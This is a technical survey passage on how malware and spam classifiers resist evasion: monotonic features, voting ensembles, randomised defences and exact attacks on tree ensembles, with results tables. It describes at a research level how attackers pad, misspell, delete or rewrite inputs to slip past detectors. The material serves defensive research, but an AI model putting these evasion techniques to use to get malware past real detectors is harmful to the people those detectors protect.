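Suppose a PDF detector has two features, the number of scripts s and the number of pages p. An ordinary classifier might learn the score 3s − 0.5p, because long documents are usually harmless. A monotonic classifier can't use a negative weight, so it might learn the score 3s. Both have a threshold of 2.

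| File | Scripts | Pages | 3s − 0.5p | 3s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware | 1 | 1 | 2.5 (flagged) | 3 (flagged) |
| The same malware with nine blank pages added | 1 | 10 | −2 (passes) | 3 (flagged) |
| Harmless ten-page form with a script | 1 | 10 | −2 (passes) | 3 (flagged) |

The blank pages get the malware past the ordinary classifier but not the monotonic one. The monotonic classifier also flags the harmless form, which has the same values for both features as the padded malware. No classifier using only these two features could catch the padded malware without also flagging the form, so avoiding the false alarm would require better features.

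### Hand-picked features against EMBER

The guarantee holds only if attackers can increase the features' values but not decrease them. In *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz chose 40 features of Windows programs with this in mind. They assumed the attacker can modify a finished program but doesn't have its source code. Such an attacker can easily add a section or import another function, but can't easily remove one. The 40 features include the number of sections, the number of imported functions and signs of tampering, such as a missing digital signature.

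Many features in the much larger EMBER set can decrease in value. One group records each character's share of all readable text in the program. If a character accounts for 10 of the 100 characters in that text, an attacker can cut its share from 10% to 5% by adding 100 other characters, without removing anything.

Gimenez and colleagues trained their classifiers on 12,000 harmless programs and 12,000 malicious ones from 120 malware families. They calculated AUC on 4,611 other harmless programs and 55,000 malicious ones from 550 different families. To measure resilience, they ran eight attacks on 200 malicious programs that the classifier had detected. The attacks came from the public software package secml-malware and changed real programs without breaking them. Each attack had 60 seconds per program. The resilience figures below are the share of these programs that the classifier still detected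 under every one of the eight attacks.

| Features | Random forest: AUC | Random forest: resilience | Monotonic boosted trees: AUC | Monotonic boosted trees: resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | 96.2% | 81.0% | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 hand-picked | 94.6% | 98.5% | 76.2% | 100% |
| EMBER features selected automatically | 95.2% | 100% | 86.7% | 100% |

The monotonic trees did worse than the forest on EMBER, because monotonicity doesn't guarantee protection against evasion when attackers can lower feature values. Nothing evaded the trees when they used the hand-picked features, but their AUC was only 76.2%.

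### Letting recorded attacks choose the features

Choosing features by hand requires an expert who knows what attackers can do. Gimenez and colleagues also tested an automatic method, which produced the last row of the table. They collected 1,033 altered programs, calculated how each feature had changed from the original program, and kept only the EMBER features that never decreased. With these features, the random forest had a slightly higher AUC than with the hand-picked ones, and no attack evaded it.

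The 100% result does not show how the detector would do against a different attack. The paper names secml-malware as its only source of attacks and reports no test with an attack held out of feature selection. The test therefore shows only that features these attacks had never lowered also protect against what appear to be the same attacks applied to other programs. Even for the same attacks, finding no evasions among 200 programs is compatible with a true evasion rate of up to about 1.5%, and an attacker with more than 60 seconds might do better.

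The proof also doesn't cover the random forest, because an ordinary forest's score can fall when a feature rises. The forest may have done well because many of the selected features did not change under these attacks. The proof applies to the monotonic trees, as long as attackers can make only changes that never lower the selected features. The monotonic trees' AUC was 8.5 points lower than the forest's.

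Adversarial training on the same 1,033 examples led to a different compromise. It raised the random forest's AUC to 97.6%, and about 95% of attacks failed.

### Learning combinations that cannot fall

Dropping every feature that an attack has lowered can discard useful information. Windows programs can create a file with either of two system functions, which the paper calls CreateFile and CreateFileEx. If an attacker replaces one with the other, one count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1. The automatic method would drop the count that fell, but the sum of the two counts stays the same, so it is safe to use. Li and Vorobeychik merged interchangeable words in a similar way, but they had to define the groups in advance.

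Gimenez and colleagues built a neural network, ERDALT, that learns such combinations from recorded attacks. Its first layer, L, calculates weighted sums of the original features, and the remaining layers are monotonic. For each recorded attack, let δ be the list of changes it made to the features. Training penalises L whenever L(δ) contains a negative number. In the example, δ = (−1, +1). If L adds the two counts, L(δ) = −1 + 1 = 0, so there is no penalty.

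Because L only calculates weighted sums, the effect of several changes is the sum of their separate effects:

L(x + δ₁ + δ₂) = L(x) + L(δ₁) + L(δ₂)

If L(δ) has no negative entries for any of these changes δ, no sequence of them can lower the first layer's outputs. The rest of the network is monotonic, so the score can't fall either.

This guarantee requires training data that includes every possible δ. It also assumes there are only finitely many, for example because each transformation changes every program's features in the same way. Pierazzi and colleagues' work on side effects makes this doubtful, since inserting the same code into two programs can change their features differently.

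The table shows the effect of each part of the design, using EMBER features.

| Network | AUC | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| With the first layer only | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| With monotonic layers only | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| With both (ERDALT) | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The two parts work much better together than either alone. But 4% of programs still evaded detection, so the conditions for the guarantee did not fully hold in practice. Adding adversarial training stopped all the attacks but reduced AUC to 85.5%.

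### The accuracy cost of strict monotonicity

A monotonic classifier can't treat the presence of any feature as evidence that a file is harmless. With the 40 hand-picked features, this restriction reduced the AUC of boosted trees from 92.3% to 76.2% and of a neural network from 89.9% to 69.0%. With the automatically selected features, the AUC of boosted trees fell less, from 93.8% to 86.7%.

Incer and colleagues reported that their detection rate dropped by about 13%, which they considered a tradeoff for security. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) note in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* that this detector caught 62% of malware in a time-aware test on a dataset of more than 1.1 million programs. When they trained similar boosted trees on a much smaller and easier set of PDF files, accuracy was about 99%, but the false positive rate was about 1.8%, compared with 0.07% for an ordinary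 neural network.

The most recent evidence comes from Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, which used 224,965 Android apps from the Google Play store. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, tested it on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, and updated it each month with 400 newly labelled apps. The attacks inserted up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps into each malicious one. The table gives F1-scores without an attack, which are low for every detector because apps changed over the long test period and only about 10% were malicious.

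| Type of classifier | Ordinary | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% |
| Boosted trees | 38.1% | 23.9% |
| Neural network with a fixed list of features | 37.5% | 13.1% |
| Herzog and colleagues' design | 48.1% | 38.4% |

A white-box attack evaded the first three ordinary classifiers essentially every time and the fourth in 96.5% of cases. None of the attacks evaded a monotonic classifier. The whole classifier has to be monotonic to resist these attacks. When Herzog and colleagues made only the last layer of the neural network monotonic, its F1-score fell by 20 points and the white-box attack still always succeeded.

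Their own monotonic detector, MalSets, processes an app in four steps:

1. A general language model turns the name of each feature, such as a permission, into a list of numbers.
2. A small neural network turns each list into 200 values.
3. For each of the 200 positions, the detector keeps only the highest value among all the app's features.
4. It adds up the 200 highest values, using weights that are never negative.

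Adding a feature can raise these maximums but can't lower them, so the score can't fall. The network in step 2 doesn't have to be monotonic, because it processes each feature separately. This makes the detector more flexible than a network whose weights must all be non-negative.

MalSets can also use features that did not exist when it was trained. A typical detector has a fixed list of 10,000 features and ignores all others. In this dataset, it ignored about three quarters of each app's features, so many malicious apps appeared to have only a subset of some harmless app's features. For 32% of the malware, a monotonic detector with the fixed list would have to give some harmless app at least as high a score, however it was trained. With all the features, this was true of only 3%.

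Whether the remaining loss is worthwhile depends on how common such attacks are. Herzog and colleagues also simulated an attacker who alters every malicious app, and let the detectors learn from the altered apps during their monthly updates. The ordinary version of their design then had an F1-score of 36.7%, or 30.3% when the attacker also tried to keep altered apps from being selected for labelling. MalSets scored 38.4% in both cases. Being monotonic therefore lowered the F1-score by 9.7 points when there were no attacks and raised it by 1.7 to 8.1 points when every malicious app was altered. With monthly updates like these, MalSets would probably be the better choice only if most malware authors used such attacks.

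### When attackers learn a new transformation

A guarantee based on one-way features holds only if attackers can't lower them. Herzog and colleagues didn't test removing or disguising features, although they acknowledge that both are feasible. They describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem.

Chen and colleagues tested monotonic PDF detectors against attackers who can delete content as well as insert it. They calculated the share of malicious files that a detector would still catch after any possible change of a given kind. They compared monotonic trees with a neural network trained to resist both insertions and deletions. During training, they calculated the full range of scores that each kind of change could produce. The two detectors had false positive rates of 1.8% and 1.9%. In the table, a branch is an object directly under the root of the PDF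 tree, together with everything below it.

| Changes the attacker can make | Monotonic trees | Neural network trained for both |
|---|---|---|
| Any number of insertions | 99.0% | 89.0% |
| Deletions within one branch | 7.7% | 99.0% |
| Deletions within two branches | 0% | 58.6% |

The monotonic trees had almost no guaranteed protection against deletions. The share of working malware that could evade them by deleting one branch may be lower than 92%, because the branch may contain the malicious script. Chen and colleagues also found feature lists that evaded the monotonic trees for all 3,416 test files, with at most 15 changes each. One of their examples deletes the path /Names/JavaScript/Names, which Tong and colleagues had identified as conserved, so the resulting file would probably be harmless.

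Results were less extreme in a test with real files from a reverse mimicry attack, in which the attacker inserts malicious content into a harmless PDF. The monotonic trees caught 48.8% of these files and the neural network trained for both kinds of change caught 50.8%, while an ordinary neural network caught none. The proof for monotonic classifiers does not cover this attack because it applies only when the attacker starts from a file that the classifier already detects.

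When a new attack appears, the designer has to record which features it lowers, remove or combine them, and retrain to restore the guarantee. With automatic selection, each new attack can only shrink the set of usable features. ERDALT can keep some of the lowered features in combinations, but if attackers learn to both add and remove the same item, the first layer has to satisfy L(δ) ≥ 0 and L(−δ) ≥ 0. This requires L(δ) = 0, so the detector can't use that item at all.

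Conserved features can also stop being conserved if attackers find another way to run their malicious code. In a later version of their study, Tong and colleagues tested attacks that changed the conserved features in real files. The detectors trained with those features held fixed remained resilient, perhaps because they still used thousands of other features. It is less clear how accurate the list of conserved features has to be. Tong and colleagues found that lists drawn up by experts were usually, but not always, good enough.

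## Why combining classifiers can raise the cost of evasion

Many detectors combine several classifiers, and researchers often report that these ensembles are harder to evade. For instance, Katzir and Elovici found ensembles more resilient than single models in dynamic malware classification, and described this resilience as inherent. But Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, found random forests and boosted trees highly vulnerable to evasion (see the next section).

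Combining classifiers can make evasion harder only if the classifiers differ from one another. If every member of an ensemble relies on the word "cheap", a spammer can fool them all by misspelling it.

### Averaging spreads the weight

In 2009, Aleksander Kołcz and Choon Hui Teo suggested averaging to even out a spam filter's weights. The designer trains several linear classifiers on the same messages, each using a random subset of the words, and averages their weights. Normally, a very informative word gets most of the weight, and other words that carry the same information get little. Classifiers trained without that word give the others more weight.

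In an invented example, three members each lack one of three words:

| Classifier | "cheap" | "watches" | "order" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single classifier with all three words | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Member without "order" | 3 | 1 | – |
| Member without "watches" | 3 | – | 1 |
| Member without "cheap" | – | 2 | 2 |
| Average of the three members | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A message with all three words scores 4 under both the single classifier and the average. If the threshold is 1.5, misspelling "cheap" lowers the single classifier's score to 1, and the message gets through. The average falls only to 2, so the spammer has to misspell a second word.

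The average is a linear classifier with one weight per word, so it runs as fast as a single filter. A designer could get the same protection by setting those weights directly, for example by capping them.

Bagging, a related method, gives each member a random sample of the training messages instead of a subset of the words. In 2010, researchers tested both methods on the TREC 2007 emails with ensembles of 5, 10 or 20 members. They used 20,000 messages for training, the next 20,000 for testing, and 20,000 words as features. The simulated attacker knew every weight and changed the most influential words first. The researchers measured resilience with a score equivalent to the average detection rate at false positive rates up to 10%.

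The researchers also tried to learn new weights for SpamAssassin, which adds up the results of hundreds of yes-or-no tests, such as whether an email's header is malformed. They used the 549 tests that were positive for at least one email. The table compares each ensemble with a single classifier of the same type.

| Task | Bagging | Random feature subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Words, logistic regression | More resilient | Slightly more resilient, except with five members |
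| Words, support vector machine | More resilient | No more resilient |
| SpamAssassin's tests, both types | About the same | Almost always more resilient |

Nine of SpamAssassin's tests come from a built-in text classifier and are far more informative than the rest. When each member of an ensemble is trained on a random subset of the tests, some members get few or none of these nine, so the other tests gain weight. With bagging, every member still has all nine.

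On clean mail, the ensembles of word filters nearly always did slightly better than a single filter. With SpamAssassin's tests, ensembles built on random subsets often did worse than a single classifier, sometimes significantly. SpamAssassin's developers had already adjusted its default weights by hand to make it more resilient, and these weights were much more even than any the researchers' algorithms produced. The default weights did worse on clean mail than the single classifiers but were much harder to evade.

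In these tests, unlike in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, classifiers with more even weights were usually harder to evade. But in some cases random subsets made the support vector machine's word weights slightly more even without making it any harder to evade, so a designer still has to test an ensemble with simulated attacks.

The attacker's knowledge mattered far more than whether the filter was an ensemble. An attacker with full knowledge could cut the average detection rate of the logistic regression filters to 80% by changing fewer than 20 words. An attacker who misjudged the importance of many words had to change more than 60, and one who chose words at random had to change more than 400. This was true of both single filters and ensembles.

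### Members that the attacker must fool separately

An ensemble can also force an attacker to fool several classifiers instead of one, depending on how it combines their outputs. In 2009, Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju showed that an impostor can get past an identity check that combines several biometric traits by faking only one of them. Suppose a system averages a face score and a fingerprint score, and accepts anyone above 0.5. An impostor whose fake fingerprint scores 1.0 gets in with a face score of just 0.1, because the average is 0.55.

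With voting, an extreme score counts for no more than any other vote. If no two classifiers share a feature, voting also guarantees some robustness to ℓ₀ attacks, which change a limited number of features by any amount. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ₀ Adversarial Attacks*, call this design feature partition aggregation. The designer divides the features into separate sets, trains one classifier on each set, and combines their predictions by voting.

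Changing one feature affects the input of only one member, so changing r features alters at most r votes. Each altered vote narrows the lead by two, because one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If the winning category has v₁ votes and the other has v₂, the verdict is therefore safe against

r = ⌊(v₁ − v₂) / 2⌋

changed features, where the brackets mean rounding down. Suppose 11 members vote 9 to 2 that an email is spam:

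| Features changed | Worst possible vote | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 to 2 | Spam |
| 3 | 6 to 5 | Spam |
| 4 | 5 to 6 | Harmless |

Three changes cannot overturn the result. Four might, but only if they affect four different members and reverse each one's vote.

The formula assumes that a tie goes to the original winner. If 12 members vote 9 to 3 to block a message, three changed votes can produce a tie. The filter is guaranteed to withstand changes to three features if it blocks tied messages, but only two if it delivers them.

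The guarantee holds against a white-box attacker, however far the attacker moves each feature. It also covers poisoning of the training data. For example, an attacker who controls one sensor in a network could corrupt its readings both in every training example and when the classifier is in use, and this would still count as changing one feature.

However, the guarantee is expressed as a number of features, which may not match the attacker's effort. Adding packets to a connection changes the packet count, total size and mean size together. If these features belong to three different members, one action can alter three votes. A designer could put features that change together into the same member, so that the action alters at most one vote. Similarly, if all the features that are easy to change are in one member, an attacker limited to those features can alter only one vote.

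Such groupings may leave some members with much weaker features than others. Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend dividing the information evenly, because every wrong vote cancels a correct one.

### The accuracy lost by dividing the features

With more members, an ensemble can tolerate more changed features, but each member has less information. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured this on two tabular datasets and two image datasets. For the tabular data, they counted a predicted temperature as correct if it was within 3°C, and a predicted house price if it was within 15%. The brackets show the median number of changed features that a prediction was guaranteed to withstand.

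| Task | Features | Accuracy with fewer tolerated changes | Accuracy with more tolerated changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 128 | 85.3% (1) | 76.1% (4) |
| House prices | 352 | 84.6% (1) | 65.5% (3) |
| Handwritten digits | 784 | 96.1% (10) | 87.2% (12) |
| Small photographs | 1,024 | 75.0% (10) | 62.4% (13) |

Hammoudeh and Lowd say the extra protection comes "essentially for free" compared with randomized ablation, an earlier method that also gives guarantees. Randomized ablation takes a vote over many copies of an input, each with most of its features hidden at random. On the temperature task, its accuracy was 75.2% with a median guarantee of one feature. Compared with a less protective version of Hammoudeh and Lowd's own method, the extra protection reduces accuracy substantially. For house prices, tolerating two more changed features lowered accuracy by 19 percentage points.

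Some of the loss occurs because no member can use certain combinations of features. If one member has a connection's duration and another has its number of bytes, neither can calculate the bytes per second. How the designer divides the features can therefore matter. For photographs, giving each member pixels spaced regularly across the image worked much better than dividing the pixels at random, but no method was consistently better for the two tables.

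*Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features Corrupted* (Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues, 2019) derives the rule that a voting ensemble has to give each member roughly half as many features to tolerate twice as many changed ones. If 900 features are split among nine members, each gets 100, and a unanimous vote withstands four changes. With 18 members, each gets 50, but a unanimous vote withstands eight.

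A designer can estimate the worst-case error from clean test data, without simulating attacks. If each changed feature alters at most one vote, five changes can reduce the correct category's lead by at most ten votes. The designer then counts every test input with a lead of ten votes or less as an error. Mesterharm and colleagues did this for 25 classifiers that voted on whether printed characters were italic. The error rate was about 6% without an attack and at most about 10% with five changed features.

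If members share features, one change can alter several votes. Suppose each of ten members uses 20 features chosen at random from 100. Each feature belongs to two members on average, but about three of the features will belong to five or more. An attacker who learns which ones might overturn a unanimous vote by changing two of them. If each member has ten features of its own, the attacker has to change at least five. Mesterharm and colleagues therefore advise against random subsets when facing a strong attacker. For overlapping sets in general, Hammoudeh and Lowd note that calculating the best guarantee can be too hard in practice.

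### Disagreement as a warning

An ensemble can also help when the attacker fools many of its members but not all of them. Smutz and Stavrou (2016), in *When a Tree Falls*, tested this with PDFRate, whose random forest scores a file by the share of trees that vote "malicious". Normally, a score above 50% means malicious. They added a third verdict, "uncertain", for scores between 25% and 75%. If v is the share of trees that vote malicious, the level of agreement is

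A = 2 |v − 0.5|

A unanimous vote gives A = 1 and an even split gives A = 0. The verdict is uncertain when A is below 0.5.

The trees tend to classify files the same way when the files resemble the training data. They classify unfamiliar files differently because each tree was trained on a different sample and tested different features. Smutz and Stavrou checked 25 of the forest's 1,000 trees against nine kinds of evasion. Almost every tree did better than average on some attacks and worse on others.

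The table shows the results for 100 malicious files to which a program had added decoy content resembling harmless PDFs.

| What the attacker knows | Pass an ordinary majority vote | Harmless under the new rule | Uncertain | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 72 | 2 | 96 | 2 |
| Features and type of classifier | 85 | 7 | 93 | 0 |
| Features and training data | 74 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| All three | 95 | 33 | 67 | 0 |

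An attacker who knew everything got 95 of the 100 files past an ordinary vote among the trees. The rule for uncertain files reduced this to 33.

Treating uncertain files as suspicious is the same as lowering the threshold from 50% of the votes to 25%. This works only if few harmless files score in that range. Smutz and Stavrou checked about 100,000 PDFs from a real network, including 273 malicious ones. None of the malicious files got a harmless verdict, but 1,611 harmless files were uncertain, about six for every malicious file. When they added 200 correctly labeled suspicious or uncertain files from the same network to the training data, the number of uncertain harmless files fell to 209.

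The rule did worse against reverse mimicry, where the attacker hides malicious content in a harmless PDF. A forest trained on 10,000 public files classified 67% of these attacks as harmless, compared with 27% for a forest trained on more than 100,000 files. All of the remaining evasions hid a malicious PDF in compressed data that PDFRate did not unpack. More trees would not have helped, because the features contained no information about the hidden file.

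Smutz and Stavrou also built ensembles of support vector machines. Giving each member a random subset of features did the most to make disagreement among members a useful warning. Random subsets can therefore help reveal an attack, even though they provide weaker guarantees than separate sets.

### Letting either network raise the alarm

Averaging can help an attacker who sees the ensemble's score, because any change that lowers the average brings the app closer to passing. Suppose two networks give a malicious app scores of 0.9 and 0.7, and the threshold is 0.5. If the attacker lowers the first score to 0.2, the average falls to 0.45 and the app passes, although the second network still scores it 0.7.

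Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025), in *DeepTrust*, use two neural networks in sequence instead. Both had adversarial training, but the first network's was stronger. The detector works as follows:

1. If the first network's score is at least 0.78, the app is malicious.
2. Otherwise, if the second network's score is at least 0.5, the app is malicious.
3. If neither network flags the app, an anomaly detector determines whether the second network's harmless verdict stands or the first network decides again, this time with a threshold of 0.5.

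An attacker therefore has to get below both networks' thresholds. To test this, the researchers paired an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one and compared running the two in a simple sequence with averaging their outputs. The attacker could change up to 25 of an app's features.

| Detector | Detection, no attack | Detection under attack | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 75.4% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
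| Adversarially trained network | 81.4% | 31.4% | 1.1% |
| Average of the two | 79.6% | 21.3% | 0.5% |
| Sequence | 85.0% | 40.1% | 1.7% |

The average caught fewer attacks than the better classifier in the pair, and the same was true of the other three pairs in the study. The sequence caught the most attacks but also had the most false positives, so some of its advantage probably comes from flagging more apps overall. In another pair, the sequence had fewer false positives than the adversarially trained classifier. It caught slightly fewer attacks with 25 changes but more with 50 or 100.

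DeepTrust won a 2025 competition in Android malware detection that limited false positives to 1%. In the main test, the attacker knew the features, could submit unlimited queries and saw the detector's scores. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues later ran the same test on DeepTrust's first network alone and on two tree ensembles.

| Detector | No attack | 25 changes | 100 changes | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
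| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 1.0% |
| DeepTrust's first network alone | 80.2% | 47.0% | 12.4% | 1.7% |
| Support vector machine with capped weights | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 0.4% |
| Random forest | 54.4% | 5.3% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| XGBoost | 73.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% |

Being an ensemble clearly did not protect the random forest or XGBoost. Much of DeepTrust's resilience seems to come from how its first network was trained, since that network alone did better with 25 changes, though with more false positives. The sequence helped more with 100 changes. The other detectors produced fewer false positives than the rules allowed, so lower thresholds might have narrowed the gap.

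In a separate test, the attacker altered real apps without knowing anything about the detector. DeepTrust detected 77.7% of them, compared with 35.8% for the next-best detector. But the competition did not include an attacker who knew how DeepTrust combines its networks and could target both at once. *Adversarial Deep Ensemble* (Li and Li, 2020) points out that attackers can also combine several methods of changing malware.

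### Hiding random groups of features

A single classifier can also produce many votes if each vote uses a different part of the input. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) divide the EMBER features of Windows programs into groups of about 50. For each program, their detector makes 50 copies of the feature list, sets random groups to zero in each copy and adds noise to some of the remaining features. A boosted-tree classifier labels each copy, and the detector outputs the majority label.

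Hiding more features in each copy makes the detector less dependent on any one of them. Hammoudeh and Lowd's comparison used a version of randomized ablation that kept only 15 of the 1,024 pixels in each copy of a small photograph. If an attacker changes ten pixels, about 86% of the copies contain none of them. Giri and colleagues hide only 10% to 20% of the feature groups, so a group the attacker has altered remains in at least 80% of the copies. If that group is enough to fool the classifier, most votes will be wrong.

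The detector also calculates a certificate, which is a distance within which the verdict should not change:

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the amount of noise, p is a cautious estimate of the majority's share of votes, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. In the paper's example, 90 out of 100 votes give p ≈ 0.78, and with σ = 0.3 the certified distance is about 0.23. This is an L2 distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If one feature is an unscaled count of imported functions, adding one import changes it by 1, which is far beyond the certified distance.

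The formula comes from a proof by Cohen and colleagues for classifiers that add normally distributed noise to every feature. Giri and colleagues add noise to only some features and set others to zero, so the proof does not directly cover their detector.

They tested it with PyMetaEngine, a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing what the program does. The table gives the detection rates for rewritten malware.

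| Random noise added to the features | Ordinary classifier | Classifier with voting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.80% | 99.86% |
| In 10% of the groups | 94.77% | 99.86% |
| In 40% of the groups | 84.14% | 99.60% |

Rewriting the programs barely affected either detector. A gap between them appeared only after the researchers added random noise of the kind used to train the voting classifier. This is evidence that the voting classifier can handle corrupted data, but it is little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who chooses the most damaging changes.

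### Randomness that only slows the attacker down

Some ensembles choose at random which members to use for each input, which can make them harder for an attacker to study without making them depend on more features. In *Adversarial Pattern Classification Using Multiple Classifiers and Randomisation*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli examined randomness as a way to hide information about a classifier from the attacker.

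Suppose each of five filters relies on a different word, and misspelling that word gets a message past the filter. For each message, one provider has all five filters vote, while another picks one filter at random.

| Words misspelled | Delivered with a vote | Delivered with a random filter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 20% |
| 2 | 0% | 40% |
| 3 | 100% | 60% |
| 4 | 100% | 80% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

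A spammer who sends a million messages can get 200,000 past the random filter by misspelling one word. With the vote, the spammer has to misspell three words to get any through. The random filter is better against someone who can send only one message and needs to be sure it arrives, because that attacker has to misspell all five words. Attackers also learn less from each test message because the random filter's verdicts vary, though they can send each test several times.

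*StratDef* (Rashid and Such, 2022) uses malware detectors of different types, such as neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines, and chooses one for each prediction. It selects the detectors partly so that an evasion of one is unlikely to work on another. Rashid and Such report that this raised accuracy by more than 50% in the most difficult conditions. The simulated attackers did not know which detectors were in use, so they trained substitutes and relied on evasions carrying over. Differences between the detectors can limit this even when the attacker knows them all, but uncertainty about which one is active helps only until the attacker finds changes that fool most of them. Rashid and Such note that other researchers have shown one earlier randomised defence, developed for images, to be ineffective.

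Memarzadehsaghezi and colleagues used 600 artificial examples to test an ensemble that uses both feature selection and randomness. The ensemble has ten members and picks about a third of them at random for each input. The researchers removed one part of the design at a time. The last column shows how often the attacker needed more queries than against a single support vector machine.

| Version | Attack success rate | More queries needed |
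|---|---|---|
| Single support vector machine | 100% | – |
| Full ensemble | 32.5% | 78.1% |
| Without the random choice of members | 35.6% | 65.5% |
| Without feature selection | 51.5% | 61.4% |

The random choice lowered the attack success rate by only about three points but had a larger effect on the number of queries. Feature selection affected both measures more than the random choice did.

However, the members share many features. With ten features and ten members, the smallest feature set contains one feature and the largest contains all ten. The designer fills half of the sets from the top of a main ranking and the rest from the top of two other rankings. At least half of the members therefore use the top feature in the main ranking, and an attacker who changes it can affect all of those members at once.

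## How tree ensembles fare under stronger attacks

Random forests and boosted trees are widely used to detect malware, phishing and online fraud. Studies disagree sharply about how hard these models are to evade, partly because some common attacks don't work on trees.

### Why attacks that follow slopes fail

Attacks such as FGSM and PGD, described earlier, follow the slope of the classifier's score. A tree's output has no slope to follow, because it is constant between thresholds and jumps when a feature crosses one.

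Suppose a detector adds up two trees and flags a connection if the total is above 0:

| | Below the threshold | At or above it |
|---|---|---|
| Tree 1: duration, threshold 5 seconds | +2 | −1 |
| Tree 2: average packet size, threshold 100 bytes | +1 | −1 |

A malicious connection that lasts 3 seconds and has 80-byte packets scores 3. At 3.01 seconds or 80.1 bytes, it still scores 3, so an attacker who tests tiny changes can't tell which changes would lower the score. But making the connection 2 seconds longer lowers the score to 0, and the classifier lets it through.

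*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarey, 2026) shows how much this can distort a test. The study ran three attacks on random forests and XGBoost models, none of which requires knowledge of the model's internals. ZOO estimates the slope of the model's output by making small changes to the input and observing the result. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps those that increase the classifier's error. HopSkipJump uses only the predicted classes to search for the boundary between them.

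The Robustness Index is the average accuracy as the attack limit rises from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The average includes small limits, where most classifications are still correct, so when the index is low, accuracy at the larger limits is even lower.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing websites | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
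| | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| Traffic of connected devices | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.517 | 0.482 |
| | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| Encrypted traffic | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |
| | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

On the phishing data, XGBoost seems almost impossible to evade with ZOO, but its index falls to 0.362 under Square Attack. Increasing ZOO's steps from 20 to 200 left XGBoost's index unchanged. ZOO did better against random forests, probably because averaging many trees produces smaller and more frequent jumps in the model's output.

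Retraining on inputs altered by Square Attack raised XGBoost's index under that attack from 0.372 to 0.755 on the phishing data and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.1 points. Its index under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928, so a researcher who tested only with ZOO would have concluded that the retraining made the classifier worse. The same retraining slightly weakened the random forest, which was already fairly resilient on this dataset.

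The low accuracy figures probably overstate what a real attacker could do. The attacks could change every feature independently, even if real traffic could never have the resulting values. The figures also cover harmless inputs, which nobody has a reason to disguise, and the study did not fix the false positive rate.

### Computing the cheapest evasion exactly

Square Attack can't show that an evasion it finds is the smallest change to the input that would work. Kantchelian and colleagues solved this problem for tree ensembles by using the same flat regions that make ZOO fail. The score is constant within each region, so an attacker needs to consider only the region's closest point to the original input.

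In the example above, the two thresholds create four regions:

| Duration | Packet size | Score | Smallest change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 s | Under 100 bytes | 3 | None |
| 5 s or more | Under 100 bytes | 0 | 2 seconds |
| Under 5 s | 100 bytes or more | 1 | 20 bytes |
| 5 s or more | 100 bytes or more | −2 | 2 seconds and 20 bytes |

Only the second and fourth regions pass the detector, and the second is closer. A real ensemble has far too many regions to list, so Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the search as a mixed-integer linear program:

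1. A yes-or-no variable records the result of each threshold test. Constraints rule out contradictions, such as a duration under 5 seconds but not under 8.
2. Another variable for each leaf, or end point of a tree, records whether the input reaches it. Exactly one leaf per tree is active, and it must match the test results.
3. The values of the active leaves must add up to a different verdict from the original one.
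4. Among all solutions, the solver finds the one with the smallest distance from the original input.

If the solver proves that no solution exists, there is no evasion. Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every ensemble. In practice, the solver could still handle ordinary forests and boosted trees.

Researchers compared two tree ensembles with other classifiers on images of handwritten twos and sixes. For 100 images that every classifier labeled correctly, they looked for the smallest change that would make each classifier mislabel the image, measured by the number of pixels changed and by the L1, L2 and L∞ distances. Both tree ensembles had error rates of 0.25% or less, but they were the easiest to evade on all four measures. Even two linear classifiers with an error rate of 1.5% were harder to evade.

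The comparison between tree ensembles and linear classifiers is sound because the solver found the exact minimum change needed to evade each. The neural network and a support vector machine with a curved boundary seemed hardest to evade, but the researchers could only approximate their minimums. The true minimums could be lower, so the lead of these two models over the trees is less certain.

Kantchelian and colleagues then tried to harden the boosted trees. Before adding each new tree, they used a fast approximate attack to change up to 28 pixels in every training image and added the altered images to the training data with their correct labels. Over 1,000 rounds, the model trained on more than 11 million altered images. Measured by the number of pixels an attacker had to change, it became the hardest of all the classifiers to evade, and its error rate was still only 0.20%. But it became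 easier to evade than the original trees on the other three measures.

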